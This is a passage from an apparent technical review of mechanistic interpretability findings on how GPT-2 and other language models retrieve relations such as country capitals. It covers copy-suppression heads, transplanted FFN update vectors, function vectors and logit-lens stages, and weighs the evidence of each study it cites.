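A cosine also doesn't measure size, so the intercept could point in the right direction and still be too short to change the order of the two words. Its inner product with u_capital − u_country would give its contribution in logits. A better test would be to subtract the intercept at layer 10 and see whether the country stays ahead. Lv and colleagues did this subtraction in the last layer, where it raised the capital's probability, but they report none for layer 10.

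### Heads that push the country down

Path patching also identified two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that lower the capital's logit. In their study of names, Wang and colleagues had already found that both heads lower the logits of the names they attend to. They speculate that this limits the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what L10H7 does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It happens only when the model is already predicting a word that occurs earlier in the text.

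To test the account, they first examined the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when a token is the running prediction, the head's strongest match in the text is that same token. For 84.70%, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

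A capital prompt triggers this mechanism. By the end of layer 9, "France" is a strong running prediction and also appears in the prompt, so L10H7 should attend to it and suppress it. Argument formation would therefore cause part of the argument's later suppression, even in text with no relation to apply. The capital isn't suppressed this way in a prompt without worked examples, because it doesn't appear there.

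Lv and colleagues tested the two heads on their prompts by removing the country's identity from the heads' input. The country's probability then fell somewhat less at layer 10 but still dropped steeply at layer 11, and the capital's rose only slightly. They conclude that the heads mainly suppress the country. The capital may score lower in path patching because its unembedding vector resembles the country's, or because a later FFN receives less information about the country.

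Removing only one head could have understated the effect, because McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 often takes over when L10H7 is missing. The word that L10H7 would have suppressed is still there for L11H10 to suppress. Lv and colleagues blocked both heads, so their result doesn't have this problem.

### Could suppression alone produce the switch?

Ortu and colleagues found a case where pushing one word down does bring the right answer to the top. They gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and it repeated the false word in 96% of them. Two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 70% of the suppression of the false word by attention heads. They lower its logit and add little to that of the true answer. Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying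 the weight they give to the false word by five raised it from 4% to 50%.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication, confirmed that the true answer gains because the copied word is suppressed. Both here and in capital prompts, a word from the prompt competes with a word from the model's training, and the same two heads suppress the prompt's word.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, ran the same intervention with a true statement in place of the false one. Strengthening the two heads now reduced the share of prompts answered correctly, to below 90% when they multiplied the weights by five and below 70% at ten. The heads suppress repeated words in general and don't specifically favour facts. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect at moderate settings, so the result is specific to these two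 heads.

They also noticed that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contained the true answer. With the weights multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Most capital prompts are in this harder group, because "France" doesn't contain "Paris". If suppression only removes the leading word, the second-ranked word takes its place, and often that isn't the answer. So for the model to answer "Paris", something else must already have raised it to second place.

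The order of events in GPT-2 Small also limits how much suppression can explain. L10H7 acts in the attention step of layer 10, but the country is still ahead after that step, and the capital takes the lead only once the FFN has run. L11H10 acts a layer too late to cause the switch, though it can add to the country's later decline. Most likely, L10H7 narrows the country's lead and the FFN then puts the capital ahead. Suppression is probably the smaller cause, since blocking both heads changed so little.

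Part of the argument's falling curve in the X-shaped plots could come from a general tendency to suppress repeated words. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 Medium as well.

To measure how much each component contributes, one could add up the effects of L9H8, L10H0, L10H7 and the layer-10 FFN on the capital's logit minus the country's, using the same prompt. The published figures can't be added this way because Lv and colleagues report percentage changes in the capital's logit for the heads and cosines for the FFN.

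## Can the update that produces Warsaw from Poland be moved to another prompt?

If the FFN of layer 19 applies a general "capital of" function to Poland, the vector it adds should also work on other countries. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by moving the vector into a prompt that has nothing to do with capitals:

1. They ran the question about Poland and saved the output of the FFN at the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw". This saved output is the update vector.
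2. They ran a second prompt, a meaningless sequence of words that repeats and stops where "China" is due next. The model predicts "China" because it copies the pattern.
3. In layers 18 to 23 of this second run, they discarded the FFN outputs and put the saved vector in their place.

The transplant succeeds on this prompt if the model now ranks "Beijing" first. The repeating sequence doesn't mention capitals, so the relation most likely comes from the saved vector.

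### How often the transplant works

Moving the vector to a prompt with a different country or word made the target word the top token in 21.3% of the country-capital cases, 53.5% of the uppercasing cases and 7.8% of the past-tense cases.

Requiring the capital to rank first is demanding, since a capital that climbs from rank 500 to rank 2 counts as a failure. The repeating prompt probably also gives the argument a large lead, because GPT-2 assigns high probability to continuing a repeated sequence. The low rates are therefore compatible with a vector that usually pushes in the right direction.

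They are also compatible with a vector that contains a good deal of information about Poland. The FFN computed its output from a stream in which "Poland" ranked first, so it may raise "Warsaw" more than other capitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the saved vector adds 5 to the logit of "Warsaw", adds 3 to that of any other capital and subtracts 1 from that of any country. If we ignore the final normalisation, the logits change as follows:

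| Prompt predicts | Token | Before | Vector added once | Vector added twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | China | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| China | Beijing | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| China | Warsaw | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Kenya | Kenya | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Kenya | Warsaw | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Adding the vector once or twice makes "Beijing" the top prediction because it already ranked close behind "China". "Nairobi" starts further behind "Kenya", so adding the vector once leaves "Kenya" on top, and adding it twice makes "Warsaw", the answer to the original question, the top prediction. The same vector can therefore look like a general function when tested on one country and like information specific to Poland when tested on another. Counting which word ranks first in the failed cases would help distinguish a vector that is too weak from one that promotes the wrong city.

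The amount added also matters in the real experiment. Putting the saved vector into six layers adds it to the residual stream six times, while the original prompt received it once. It also removes the normal outputs of those six FFNs, so the two runs differ by more than one added vector.

The transfer was weaker in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, but GPT-J does have a portable representation of "capital of". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracted one from its attention heads. The researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with worked examples of a task, selected the ten heads whose averages did most to restore correct answers on prompts with scrambled examples, and added those ten averages to get what they call a function vector. Adding a task's function vector at layer 9 to a query with no examples raised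 GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks, including capitals, capitalising and the past tense, from 5.5% to 57.5%.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 21.3%, because Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model answers correctly after ten worked examples, and averaged over many source prompts. Averaging would cancel most of the Poland-specific content in the toy example above, which may be one reason their vectors transfer better to other prompts.

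### Words that split into several tokens

Tokenisation also limits the success rates. The inserted vector acts at one position, where the model predicts one token. If the tokenizer splits the target word, the vector has to make the model predict the first fragment, such as "Pur" for "Purple". A vector saved from a prompt with a one-token answer may do this poorly, since a fragment's unembedding vector reflects all the words that start with it.

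The present and past forms of the verbs here start with different tokens, so the model can't produce the past tense by writing the present form and adding "-ed". It has to replace one vocabulary entry with another, and the direction between the two entries may vary more from verb to verb than the direction from a lower-case word to its capitalised form does from word to word. This might explain some of the gap between 7.8% and 53.5%, but it is only a guess.

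*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), which moves a hidden state instead of an FFN output, found that its transplants also work when the answers are split into two tokens.

### Adding the update to a question without an example

Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium gets to "Poland" on the capital question but not to "Warsaw". When Merullo and colleagues inserted the update vector into the model on such questions, accuracy on capitals rose from 5.6% to 33.0%.

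The zero-shot question already contains the words "capital of Poland", so the model is given the relation, and some of its failures may be due to format, such as starting a full sentence with "The". The vector may raise the score partly by supplying a missing function application step, but a vector that only made the model begin with a city name would raise it too. The meaningless prompt is the better test of whether the vector carries a relation, even though its success rate is lower.

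Later work shows that this worry matters in practice. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) studies cases in which a model knows a fact but fails to produce it when the request takes a certain form. The remedy is to transplant the hidden state from the end of a request that works. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, the transplant at layer 4 gave 96.3% accuracy when the state came from a request for the same fact, 95.1% when it came from a request for a different fact, 94.6% when it came from a question about currency and 92.8% when it came from one about population. Most of what the state contributes is therefore not specific to the relation. If a past-tense vector also raised accuracy on zero-shot capital questions, much of the gain from 5.6% to 33.0% would have to be similarly generic.

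Experiments avoid this problem when the bare query gives no hint of the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used prompts made of a word and an arrow. They saved the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with ten worked examples and inserted it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples.

| Experiment | Model | What moves | Without it | With it |
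| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merullo and colleagues, capitals | GPT-2 Medium | Output of one FFN | 5.6% | 33.0% |
| Todd and colleagues, six tasks | GPT-J | Summed average outputs of ten heads | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Todd and colleagues, six tasks | Llama 2 70B | Summed average outputs of 100 heads | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Dong and colleagues, knowledge tasks | Llama-13B | Whole hidden state | 6.9% | 68.8% |

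The models, tasks and scoring rules differ, so we can't use the table to rank the methods, but it shows that a relation can be moved between prompts in several models and through different components. Llama-13B scores 69.5% on the same tasks with one real worked example and no transplant, almost exactly its score with the transplanted state. Dong and colleagues propose that such a state acts as a single worked example blended from the ten originals.

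### One abrupt step or several small ones

Merullo and colleagues describe function application as abrupt, and the top token does change at a single layer. If layer 19 had a special role, inserting the update vector there should help much more than inserting it at any other single layer. In their results, it helps about equally at every layer from 18 on.

The equal effects are unsurprising because a vector added to the residual stream at layer 18 is still in the sum at layer 23, so it contributes to the logit of "Beijing" in either case. They are what one would expect if the vector points directly towards the answer and the remaining layers do little with it. They would be hard to explain if the vector encoded an operation for later layers to carry out, because no layers would remain after an insertion at layer 23.

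Function vectors from attention heads behave in the second way. Todd and colleagues found that adding them has strong effects in the early and middle layers but much weaker ones in the late layers, and concluded that the vectors trigger later nonlinear computation. Adding one to GPT-J works at layer 9 of 28, before the stages that the logit lens would show. Both kinds of vector can make a model name a capital, but probably the attention heads supply something like a request for a capital, while the late FFN supplies something closer to the step from the country to the city.

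*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the vectors also worked best at early layers, 2 to 8, in six newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens could read the answers only at layers 28 to 32. Decoding the vectors gave incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time.

The single-layer replacements are weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention. They show that layers 18 to 23 can all receive the update, but not that the FFN at each of these layers produces part of it. The gradual rise in the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "Poland" on the unmodified prompt is better evidence for that. Together, the two results make a sudden change at one layer look unlikely.

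### Subtracting the update

If uppercasing is the addition of a fixed vector, subtracting that vector should lowercase a capitalised word. Merullo and colleagues found that it did, which is good evidence that the vector encodes the difference between the two forms. A vector that only strengthened capitalised words in general could also have uppercased words when added, but subtracting it would be less likely to produce the right lower-case word.

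The same property means that some functions can't work by addition. Suppose one vector d turned every adjective into its opposite. Then "possible" + d would have to equal "impossible", and "impossible" + d would have to equal "possible". Adding the two equations gives 2d = 0, so d does nothing. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give this as their reason for not expecting vector arithmetic to handle opposites. Yet the antonym vector of Todd and colleagues makes GPT-J produce opposites in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence around the word. No fixed offset could do this, so the vector must be triggering some further computation.

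Dong and colleagues turned the idea into an experiment on Llama-7B. They took a task and its reverse, such as uppercasing and lowercasing letters, and mixed them in one prompt, so that "a" should become "A" and "B" should become "b". Uppercasing and lowercasing want opposite vectors, and one would expect a single vector to fail on the mixture. The results for three tasks, as percentages, were:

| Task | Forward, transplant | Reverse, transplant | Mixed, transplant | Mixed, worked examples |
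| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uppercasing | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |

On the mixed uppercasing task, the model usually outputs the right letter in the wrong case when given the transplanted state. It scores 100% with the worked examples in view, so the single transplanted vector captures less than the model can do. On the mixed past-tense task, the model does poorly either way.

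Their explanation differs from the offset argument. They assume that one worked example gives the model a matrix W of rank one, which sends every input to a multiple of a single vector. If W maps x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of that vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. Copying corresponds to c = 1. Antonyms would correspond to c = −1 if the model represented opposites roughly as negatives of each other, which would explain why they survive the mixing fairly well. The proof applies to a simplified attention model, so it supports the explanation for Llama-7B but doesn't establish it.

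### What newer models add

The early experiments often tested a vector on prompts much like its source, and the 2026 experiments improve on this. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf wrote eight templates in different styles, such as a plain sentence and a notation like capital(Poland), and moved vectors between them. For the best tasks in base Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points when the template changed. Past tense, the weakest relation in the GPT-2 Medium transplant, reached 82% to 98% across the six models when the template stayed the same. Its low score in GPT-2 Medium therefore probably doesn't mean that a vector can't carry past tense.

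These scores somewhat overstate how well the vectors work. Nadaf tried many layers and several strengths for each vector and reported the best accuracy. Every template also contains a word that names the task, such as "capital" or "past tense", so the prompt supplies part of the relation. Accuracy with the vector also correlated strongly with the model's accuracy without it (r between 0.72 and 0.87), which would be expected if the vectors mainly bring out abilities that the prompt already partly evokes.

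Capitalising varied much more between models. It reached 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models but 3% to 9% in the Mistral models. In GPT-2 Medium it was the strongest of the three relations. How well a relation transfers seems to depend as much on the model and the method as on the relation itself.

In two other studies, transplants worked in some models but not others. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) builds a vector by hand from the hidden states of an instruction to name a country's capital, then substitutes it for a placeholder token at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model answered 85.1% of the country questions correctly, though these covered the same countries used to develop the vector. In the chat-tuned version, accuracy stayed near 5.9% whichever layer received the vector. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports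 that function vectors improved answers to bare queries in some models but couldn't be made to work in Gemma 3. A failed transplant is weak evidence that a model lacks a reusable function, because the vector may have been inserted at the wrong place or in the wrong format.

### Does the model use the same update for every country?

A successful transplant shows that the Poland update *can* turn China into Beijing. For the model to have a capital-of function in the strong sense, it would also have to use roughly the same update when someone asks it about China directly. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) writes down a formula for this strong version as a baseline:

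$$\hat{o}_j = s_j + \bar{d}_r, \qquad \bar{d}_r = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}(o_i - s_i)$$

Here s is the vector of a subject such as China, o is the vector of its answer, and the offset d̄ for relation r is the average difference between s and o over a training set T. The test is whether the offset also gives the right answer for subjects outside T.

Feucht and colleagues ran a stricter test in Llama-2-7B, with an offset from a single pair. They fed the model each country and each capital after "She travelled to" and saved the hidden states. They computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word among the candidates was Beijing. This worked 47% of the time with the raw hidden states. It worked 80% of the time when they first multiplied the states by a matrix built from attention heads that copy word meanings, which is about as often as the model answers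 correctly after five worked examples.

So the offsets are similar enough across countries to be useful, but in the raw hidden states, where the transplanted FFN output has to act, they give the right answer less than half the time. Other information in the states, such as spelling, apparently interferes. The transplant from Poland to other countries may fail for the same reason.

This arithmetic takes place outside the model, on vectors from separate runs, so it can't show that Llama-2-7B computes capitals by adding an offset. On the paper's web page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that their offsets may be the same vectors that the late FFNs of GPT-2 Medium produce. They haven't tested this, and the two findings come from different models.

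Capitals are also close to the best case for any such claim. A fixed offset is a linear map, o = Ws + b, with W set to the identity, so it has less freedom to fit than a full linear map. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that even full linear maps reproduce the model's answers more than 60% of the time for only about half of the relations it tested, and that they fit some relations poorly, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) puts the capital-city relation at the ceiling of this measure in Olmo-3-7B, and the relation between a person and their father near zero.

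A more direct test would use only the ordinary one-shot prompts. One could average the layer-19 FFN outputs over all countries except Poland, substitute that average for the FFN's output on the Poland prompt, and see whether "Warsaw" still overtakes "Poland". The average would contain nothing specific to Poland, so if "Warsaw" still won, a shared update would be enough, and the rest of the stream would determine which capital comes out. The closest existing thing to this average is the FFN intercept that Lv and colleagues isolated in GPT-2 Small, but they didn't test it this way.

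## Which relations and tasks pass through the stages?

The transplants in GPT-2 Medium involved capitals, capitalisation and the past tense. All three relations are close to one-to-one. For example, hardly any two countries share a capital. Nationality is many-to-one, because Balzac and Victor Hugo each have one nationality but are both French. "A kind of" is many-to-many, because an anaconda is both a snake and a reptile, and so is a cobra.

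Word2vec-style analogies add a fixed vector d to a word's vector to get the answer, so they can't take two different words to exactly the same answer. If Balzac + d and Hugo + d both equalled French, Balzac and Hugo would have identical vectors. According to Merullo and colleagues, Anna Gladkova and two co-authors found in 2016 that vector arithmetic fails for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as a country and its official language.

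A transformer doesn't face quite the same obstacle, because the answer only needs to have the highest logit. Suppose "Argentina" leads with a logit of 14 on one prompt and "Mexico" leads with 14 on another, while "Spanish" has a logit of 10 on both. An update that adds 6 to the logit of every language makes "Spanish" the top token on both prompts, although the two residual streams remain different. On a question about Brazil, where "Portuguese" presumably starts ahead of "Spanish", the same update would give "Portuguese". An FFN can also add a different vector for each subject. So the algebra doesn't determine whether the three stages in transformers are limited to one-to-one relations.

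### Nine tasks in GPT-2 Medium

In an appendix to the published paper, Merullo and colleagues ran six further tasks, again with one worked example in each prompt:

| Task | Example | Relation type | Accuracy | Does the argument rise first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of animal | anaconda → snake, reptile or boa | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| Nationality | Balzac → French | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
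| Official language | Argentina → Spanish | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Adjective with "un-" | able → unable | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
| Third-person verb | become → becomes | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Noun plural | album → albums | One-to-one | 51.6% | Only on some prompts |

With the three main tasks included, the argument rises on average in five of the six one-to-one relations and in none of the other three relations. This result is the basis for the claim that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations.

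Noun plurals don't fit this well, because their results are mostly negative. The appendix text includes them among the tasks in which the argument rises, but the caption under the curves is more specific and probably more reliable. If so, a relation may need to be one-to-one to pass through the stages, but being one-to-one isn't enough.

The positive results for un-adjectives and third-person verbs come from few prompts. If the curves include only correct answers, as they do for the main tasks, about 12 of a set of 100 adjectives would remain. The model may get those 12 right because they are unusually common pairs.

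GPT-2 Medium answers more than 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly without ranking the person or the country highly in its intermediate layers. The argument stage is therefore not missing from the other three tasks because the model generally fails at them, and the model can also recall facts without going through all the stages.

The nine tasks differ in more than relation type. Five of the six one-to-one tasks ask for another form of a word already in the prompt, such as "brown" and "Brown", so it isn't surprising that the original word surfaces first. The three tasks that lack the stages all ask for knowledge about the world, and capitals are the only one-to-one task that does. The table could therefore reflect a difference between word forms and facts, with capitals as the exception.

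The official-language task is the best control because it uses the same kind of argument as the capitals task. "Argentina" should be equally easy to copy to the last position in both tasks, so the difference must come from the relation. The number of countries per answer could explain it, but it could also arise because "French" is much closer to "France" in meaning and spelling than "Paris" is, or because there are far fewer official languages than capitals.

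Merullo and colleagues speculate about another explanation. In some cases the early layers may add facts about a subject at the subject's position, so that the vector at "Balzac" already contains "French". A head that reads this position can then deliver the answer directly. If the early layers have added nothing useful, the head copies the bare name, and a later FFN has to apply the relation. If this is right, which stages a prompt passes through depends on which facts the model has already retrieved at the subject's position, and this could vary between prompts for the same relation. That might explain the mixed results for plurals.

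### Later tests of other relations

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between one-to-one and other relations, so the evidence for the limit still comes from nine tasks in a single model from 2019. The later studies of other relations each lack something a retest would need.

Lv and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 14 products and their developers, such as the iPhone and Apple. The relation is generally many-to-one, since Google developed YouTube and many other products, but each developer appears only once in their list. Lv and colleagues place function application at layer 8 because the developer's probability rises there, which is weaker evidence for the stages than a switch from "iPhone" to "Apple" would be.

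The widest test of factual relations is in *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,862 facts from ten relations in Llama-3.2-3B. The relations include religions, currencies and the instruments that musicians play, and many are many-to-one. Lu and colleagues also decoded the layers at the last position, but tracked the word for the relation instead of the argument. With the English prompt "The official religion in Thailand is", they expect "religion" to rank first in the middle layers and "Buddhism" to replace it.

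Across English prompts, the relation word (or a synonym) ranked first at layer 16 in 43.3% of cases, and the correct answer ranked first most often at layer 21. So the word that ranks first before the answer does often names the function, whereas in the Poland example it names the argument. This fits the absence of an argument stage in the 2023 many-to-one tasks, but Lu and colleagues didn't plot the subject's rank, so a subject such as Thailand could still rise in rank on some prompts.

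Among Nadaf's twelve tasks, function vectors produced the right plural in 84.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For kinds of things, a many-to-many relation, the vectors worked in 8.5% of cases in base Llama-3.1-8B and 90.2% in base Gemma-2-9B. So we can't predict from the relation type alone whether a vector will evoke a relation. Nadaf's layer readings track only the correct answer, so they can't show whether an argument rises before it.

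*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) plots curves for the argument in Llama 3 (3B), but its tasks chain two relations, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish, so the curves can't be compared directly with those for a single relation.

A useful retest would separate the effect of a relation being one-to-one or many-to-one from the effect of it being a fact or a change of word form. It could include a one-to-one fact other than capitals, such as an element's atomic number, and a many-to-one change of word form, such as mapping "goes", "went" and "going" to "go". It should also use a model that gets most of the answers right, so that the curves don't depend on a handful of prompts.

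### Translation and arithmetic

Lu and colleagues found something closer to the original stages when they asked for facts in other languages. On Japanese prompts that Llama-3.2-3B gets right, the English answer begins to climb in average rank at around layer 10 and leads at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtakes it only in the last layers.

The English answer here plays the role that "Poland" plays in the capitals task. It arrives at the last position by about layer 17, and the FFNs of layers 22 to 27 do most of the conversion. But unlike "Poland", the English word isn't in the prompt, so the model must recall it before translating it, which could be described as applying one function to the output of another.

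The model often fails at this last step. Lu and colleagues found that it answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the wrong cases, it reached the correct English answer but didn't convert it. When prompted to translate the same words, it was correct 56.1% of the time.

To test whether the model lacked a cue to translate, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average residual stream on factual prompts from the average on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. Among cases where the English answer was correct, the share that ended in the correct word in the target language rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The later layers could evidently apply the function in many cases where they had not done so, which suggests that a correct argument at the last position isn't enough to trigger the next step.

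*PolyFact* (2026) reports the same failure. In its Spanish example, "London" ranks high in the later layers, but the base model doesn't convert it to "Londres". After fine-tuning with a reinforcement learning method that rewards consistent answers, the Spanish word rises in the early layers and later overtakes the English one. Training can therefore change the layer at which a word surfaces, even when the question and the correct answer stay the same.

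Similar stages occur in arithmetic. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 (9B) 16 worked examples in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The correct continuation of 3 + 3 is then 7. The logit lens readings for these prompts and for ordinary sums stay close until about layer 25 and then begin to diverge. The advantage of the ordinary answer falls sharply after layer 38, and two attention heads in layer 39 contribute much of the "+1".

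This looks like a model computing 6 and then applying "add one" to it. But attention heads write much of the change here, while in the capitals task the FFN does. Adding one is also a one-to-one function, so this example doesn't test the limit either.

### When the answer is in the prompt

All nine tasks in the 2023 paper require the model to supply an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Merullo and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, and call a task extractive if the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Their extractive version of the capitals task first states that the capital of Somalia is Mogadishu and the capital of Poland is Warsaw, then asks the usual questions.

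GPT-2 Medium skips argument formation on this prompt because attention heads can copy "Warsaw" straight from the prompt to the last position, without first moving "Poland" there. "Warsaw" leads from layer 16, three layers earlier than when the model has to recall the city. The X shape also disappears from the curves averaged over all countries.

This comparison is informative because the question and answer stay the same while the source of the answer changes. It doesn't prove that the model copied the answer from the prompt, though. Merullo and colleagues note that a model could still recall the capital from training when the prompt contains it, and give the same output.

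To test whether the two kinds of task need different components, they removed FFNs, working back from the last layers. The colour task allows a close comparison because changing one letter in the worked example, from "Silver" to "silver", changes the expected answer from "Brown", which isn't in the prompt, to "brown", which is.

Removing 24 of BLOOM's FFNs, which hold 39 billion of the model's 176 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the extractive version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the abstractive one. Merullo and colleagues found the same tendency in all six models.

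Both prompts require the model to find "brown", but only one requires it to change the word. If the late FFNs make that change, a model without them would answer "brown" to both prompts and get only one right, which would explain the gap. If most of BLOOM's wrong answers on the abstractive prompts were the correct colour in lower case, this would be strong evidence that the removed FFNs apply the function.

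Results from GPT-2 Medium support the same conclusion. The full model scores 41% on the abstractive colour prompts, but 4.5% without the top third of its FFNs. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the removed outputs with a capitalising vector that was the same for every prompt, accuracy rose to 29.5%, recovering most of the loss. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to 0%.

Removing FFNs is a crude intervention because it gives the remaining attention heads a residual stream unlike any in training. The 17-point loss on the extractive task may reflect this disruption. The capitals version of the test is also harder to interpret than the colour version. Stating the capital in the prompt makes the question much easier, so a large difference in accuracy could partly reflect difficulty.

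### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

When a prompt states a false capital, copying from the prompt and recalling the fact lead to different answers, as with the false statements about the iPhone in the experiments on GPT-2 Small. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They combined countries and false capitals into 62,992 prompts, had the model write a full sentence, and checked which city it contained.

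Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers, gave the memorised capital in 43% of cases and the false one from the prompt in 26%. The remaining 31% seems inconsistent with the statement that the models name one of the two cities at least 80% of the time. The model is more likely to give the memorised capital if the country is common in the training text, and less likely to repeat the false one if that city is common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, rely more on memory, and this shift appears first for the most common countries.

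Yu and colleagues then measured how much each attention head adds to the logit of "Warsaw" compared with that of "London", to find heads that favour either city. One head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b consistently favours the memorised capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt in 86% of cases and the memorised one in 4%. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising memorised answers from 43% to 50%.

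Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7 makes the head push against the memorised capital, whereas multiplying by zero would only remove the contribution. The result therefore shows that the head can control the outcome, but it overstates how much of the memorised answer normally comes from this head. The effect is also specific to geography. On facts from other domains, the same setting reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones.

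Yu and colleagues measured what the heads add but didn't track how the prediction changes from layer to layer, so it is unclear whether the three stages occur on these prompts. If the stages are specific to recall, "Poland" should rank first before "Warsaw" does on prompts where the model answers from memory, and "Poland" should be absent where it answers "London". Decoding the layers separately for the two groups of prompts would test this.

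Context can also select among memorised answers that are true at different times. A question about who held an office has different answers in different years, so the relation is a function only once the prompt gives a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied this in four open-weight models and found two parallel routes to the answer. In one, the year changes the vector at the subject's position, and attention heads then read the answer that fits that year. In the other, the last position takes in the year directly, and FFNs there use it to favour the right answer.

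Most questions use both routes, and their contributions add up. Late FFNs at the last position help produce the answer, as they do for capitals, but here they respond to the year. This would be hard to describe as a function applied to one argument, because the subject and the year reach the last position in different ways.

### Wording and worked examples

Even for capitals, the argument stage depends on the prompt's wording. In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues compared prompts ending in "the capital of France is" with ones ending in "France's capital is". The country's probability at layer 9 can reach 50% with the first wording but only 5% with the second. With the second, the top token at layer 9 is "located" on almost every prompt, presumably because the sentence could continue with the capital's location.

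By the top-token definition, argument formation is therefore missing at layer 9 on nearly all of these prompts, though the relation and the countries are the same as in the other wording. The important heads are largely the same too, and the capital still overtakes the country at layer 10, so the components seem to do similar work whether or not the country's name ever ranks first. The two wordings would look different if we counted the prompts on which the argument ranks first, but alike if we compared the country's logit with the capital's.

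When the prompt includes one or two completed example sentences about other countries, the two wordings give similar curves, probably because the examples rule out "located".

Examples also make the argument appear in earlier layers of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. In OPT-1.3B, they strengthen two heads in layers 17 and 18 that copy the country's name, so the capital emerges sooner. Lv and colleagues suggest that when the argument appears earlier, the model has more layers left to work on the answer.

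The effect extends to other languages. When Lu and colleagues added five worked examples before their non-English prompts, the relation word and the English answer ranked first more often, at rates closer to those for English prompts. A difference between two models in when or whether the stages occur is therefore hard to interpret unless both received the same wording and the same number of examples.

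## Do other models show the stages, and at what depth?

Merullo and colleagues gave the same one-shot prompts to six models. Four were the sizes of GPT-2, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The other two were GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 70 layers and 176 billion parameters. In most of the models, the argument's average curve rises and then crosses the answer's. They also report that the X formed by the two curves is more distinct in larger models, and that the stages occur at similar relative depths, with function application about two-thirds of the way through.

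They judged both points from the plots and list no crossing layers. The evidence is also uneven across models. GPT-J seems to go through the stages, but the update vectors transferred only weakly there for two of the three tasks. The BLOOM curves depend on a lens that works poorly on that model.

### Why the X might be clearer in larger models

Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that deeper models give more readings, one per layer. "Poland" led for four of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. If the stage always took up a sixth of the network, as it did there, it would show up in two readings in GPT-2 Small, six in GPT-2 Large and about 12 in BLOOM.

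If this explanation is right, the clarity of the X should depend on the number of layers rather than the number of parameters. The two usually increase together, but GPT-J has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and only 28 layers compared with GPT-2 XL's 48, so the X should be clearer in GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues don't compare these two models directly. They attribute the trend to size in the main text and to the number of layers in the appendix.

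Accuracy could also contribute. The curves include only correct answers, and larger models usually get more prompts right, so their curves average over more data. To separate the two explanations, one could take readings from BLOOM after every sixth layer only, which gives about as many readings as GPT-2 Small has, and use only the prompts that both models answer correctly. If BLOOM's X then became as blurred as GPT-2 Small's, the number of readings would be enough to explain the difference.

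### The crossing layers

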